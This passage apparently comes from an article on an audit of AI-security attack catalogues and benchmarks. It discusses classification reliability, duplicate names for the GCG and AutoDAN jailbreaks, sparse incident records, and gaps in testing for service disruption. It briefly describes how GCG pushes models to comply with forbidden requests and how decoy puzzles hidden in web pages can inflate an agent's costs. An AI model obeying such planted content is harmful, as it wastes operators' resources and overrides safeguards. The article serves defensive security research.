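The last column is calculated from the audit's figures but does not appear in the audit itself. Dividing by mentions lowers the rate for any category, such as jailbreaking, that has a few widely cited attacks. Dividing by distinct attacks removes most of that effect, and service disruption then ranks last, though the differences are small. Researchers have written little about service disruption, but these figures do not show that it is growing unusually fast.

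### How reliable the audit is

Iyer and colleagues had human reviewers check 200 of their pipeline's classifications, and the reviewers judged 184 (92 per cent) correct. Two experts who independently sorted 115 attacks chose the same cell 86 per cent of the time and the same leaf 70 per cent of the time. When another language model, Claude Opus 4.6, sorted the 200 attacks again, its choices matched Gemini's for the row in 94.5 per cent of cases and for the cell in 80.5 per cent.

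The 92 per cent is the share of the pipeline's classifications that one expert accepted. The other expert accepted 72 per cent. The two usually disagreed because the stricter expert wanted a more specific leaf, so the counts are most reliable for rows, less so for cells, and least so for single leaves.

A reviewer also read 13 papers to check for attacks that Gemini had missed. All 76 attacks it had extracted were real, but it had missed nine others, so it found 89.4 per cent of the 85. All nine were lesser-known, and some were described in the same paragraph as famous attacks that Gemini did extract. This weakness matters in a study of neglected attacks, because those are the ones Gemini is most likely to miss.

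The papers all came from one database, run by Promptfoo, which does not publish its criteria for including papers. Iyer and colleagues tested its coverage against the reference list of Kim and colleagues' survey of agent security. The database had only eight of the 26 relevant attack papers on that list. The techniques in the other 18 still appeared in the taxonomy because later papers in the database had cited them. The audit also leaves out attacks on training, such as poisoning and model hijacking.

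None of this affects the empty row much, because the researchers mapped the benchmarks by reading their documentation, without using Gemini. Their choice of the six benchmarks is a more serious limit. Their own list of attacks includes BenchOverflow, a 2026 paper by Feiglin and colleagues that measures how far plain prompts can make models produce too much text, which is at least close to a benchmark for service disruption. The audit shows that six well-known benchmarks don't cover service disruption, but it doesn't rule out other tests for it.

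### One attack under 29 names

Much of the work was merging different names for the same attack. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), the best-known automated jailbreak, searches for a string of characters that makes a model comply with a forbidden request. It appeared under 29 names in 376 papers, and AutoDAN, another automated jailbreak, appeared under 11 names in 259 papers. Iyer and colleagues wrote rules by hand for more than 50 such clusters of names, partly to stop the software from merging a general term like "gradient-based" with one particular attack.

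This confusion makes lag harder to measure. If a paper gives an old attack a new name, a catalogue can seem to be missing an attack it has listed for years. A label that covers many attacks can cause the opposite error. Sixty leaves in the audit's taxonomy each hold ten or more techniques, and the leaf for altered images holds 126. Someone who found that leaf could conclude that the taxonomy covers a new attack on images, although nothing in it describes how the attack works.

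Stable identifiers like those MITRE and NIST use would help if authors cited them, because a paper could introduce a new name and still give the number of the technique it extends. However, identifiers only solve the problem within one catalogue. Foundjem and colleagues present codes such as "EXF-T1041" as ATLAS identifiers for several threats, but ATLAS identifiers begin with "AML", so a reader could not look these codes up there.

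### What real attackers do

A different complaint is that catalogues are too far ahead of real attackers. Pustozerova and colleagues write that the literature on AI security is large but relatively few operational incidents have been documented. They cite Apruzzese and colleagues (2023) and Grosse and colleagues (2024) for the claim that attackers prefer cheaper methods. According to Iyer and colleagues, Grosse and colleagues surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry and found that researchers often assume attackers have more access than they would in practice. Grosse also co-wrote the paper on incident reporting, so the two papers are not fully independent.

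This does not contradict the audit, because the two studies make different comparisons. Iyer and colleagues compare benchmarks with published research, which can show that a published attack has no test but not how often criminals use it. Pustozerova and colleagues compare the literature with recorded incidents. A catalogue can easily be behind the literature but ahead of recorded incidents. Adversarial reprogramming, for example, has been in the literature since 2018, but no criminal is known to have used it.

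LLMjacking supports the complaint about researchers' priorities. Thieves who wanted to use expensive models stole passwords rather than reprogramming or extracting the models, and ATT&CK had an entry within months. The slower entries in the table mostly concern attacks that began in research, and nobody had a pressing reason to add those.

The shortage of recorded attacks is weaker evidence than it seems, because the records are sparse. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the main sources. The AI Vulnerability Database, compiled by volunteers, listed 40 vulnerabilities, all from 2022 and 2023, and ten reports. One of the reports describes a bias rather than an attack, in which a model judged the same neutral sentence differently depending on which country the sentence named.

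The AI Incident Database is much larger, with 1,366 incidents by March 2026, but it mixes attacks with accidents, such as when a self-driving car killed a pedestrian. It has fields for the attacker's intent and the type of failure. Krawczyk and colleagues found that contributors fill these in inconsistently, so nobody can reliably count the attacks by goal without rereading the reports.

Some attacks, such as membership inference, would be missing even from a well-kept database because victims rarely notice them. They are much more likely to notice stolen money or a large bill. A recorded incident is therefore good evidence that criminals use an attack, but the absence of recorded incidents is much weaker evidence that they don't, especially when the harm is a loss of secrecy.

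### What a gap does to testing and reporting

A customer-service agent could get excellent scores on all six benchmarks and still be vulnerable to an attacker who runs up its costs with a decoy puzzle hidden in a web page. Even adding the puzzle to the benchmarks would not reveal the problem, because they score what a model writes or does and do not measure what it costs to run.

Iyer and colleagues recommend recording the tokens, time and money that each query uses, along with whether the answer is right. Adding more prompts to an existing benchmark would not supply these measurements. They also want tests to state how many queries the attacker can send. This matters for attacks such as ThinkTrap, which cut a service's capacity to 1 per cent of normal with only five requests a minute. A limit on requests might not stop so slow an attack.

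Gaps in a catalogue are especially harmful to incident reporting. If a form has no category for an attack, one company may file it under denial of service, another under billing errors and a third under "other". Nobody then sees that all three had the same problem. If a catalogue adds entries only after real incidents, this can help keep the category out, because the incidents that would justify adding it are filed under other categories.

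The EU's AI Act requires operators of high-risk systems to keep logs for at least six months. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that this may be too short when an attacker plants instructions in an agent gradually. If the harm appears in the eighth month, the company may no longer have the log showing where the instructions came from, and may report the event as an unexplained failure.

A catalogue that lists too many attacks can also cause problems, because a small security team could use its few days of testing on laboratory attacks and never check who has the credentials for its model account. MITRE's maturity levels help the team choose what to test, but an attack rated "feasible" may already have been used without any victim noticing.

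Plainly describing what happened in an incident report takes little effort and guards against a missing category. Suppose a company records that an agent's answers were correct but its token use rose fortyfold after it read a certain page. Somebody can reclassify that incident years later, under whatever name the attack has by then, which they couldn't do if the report contained only the word "availability".
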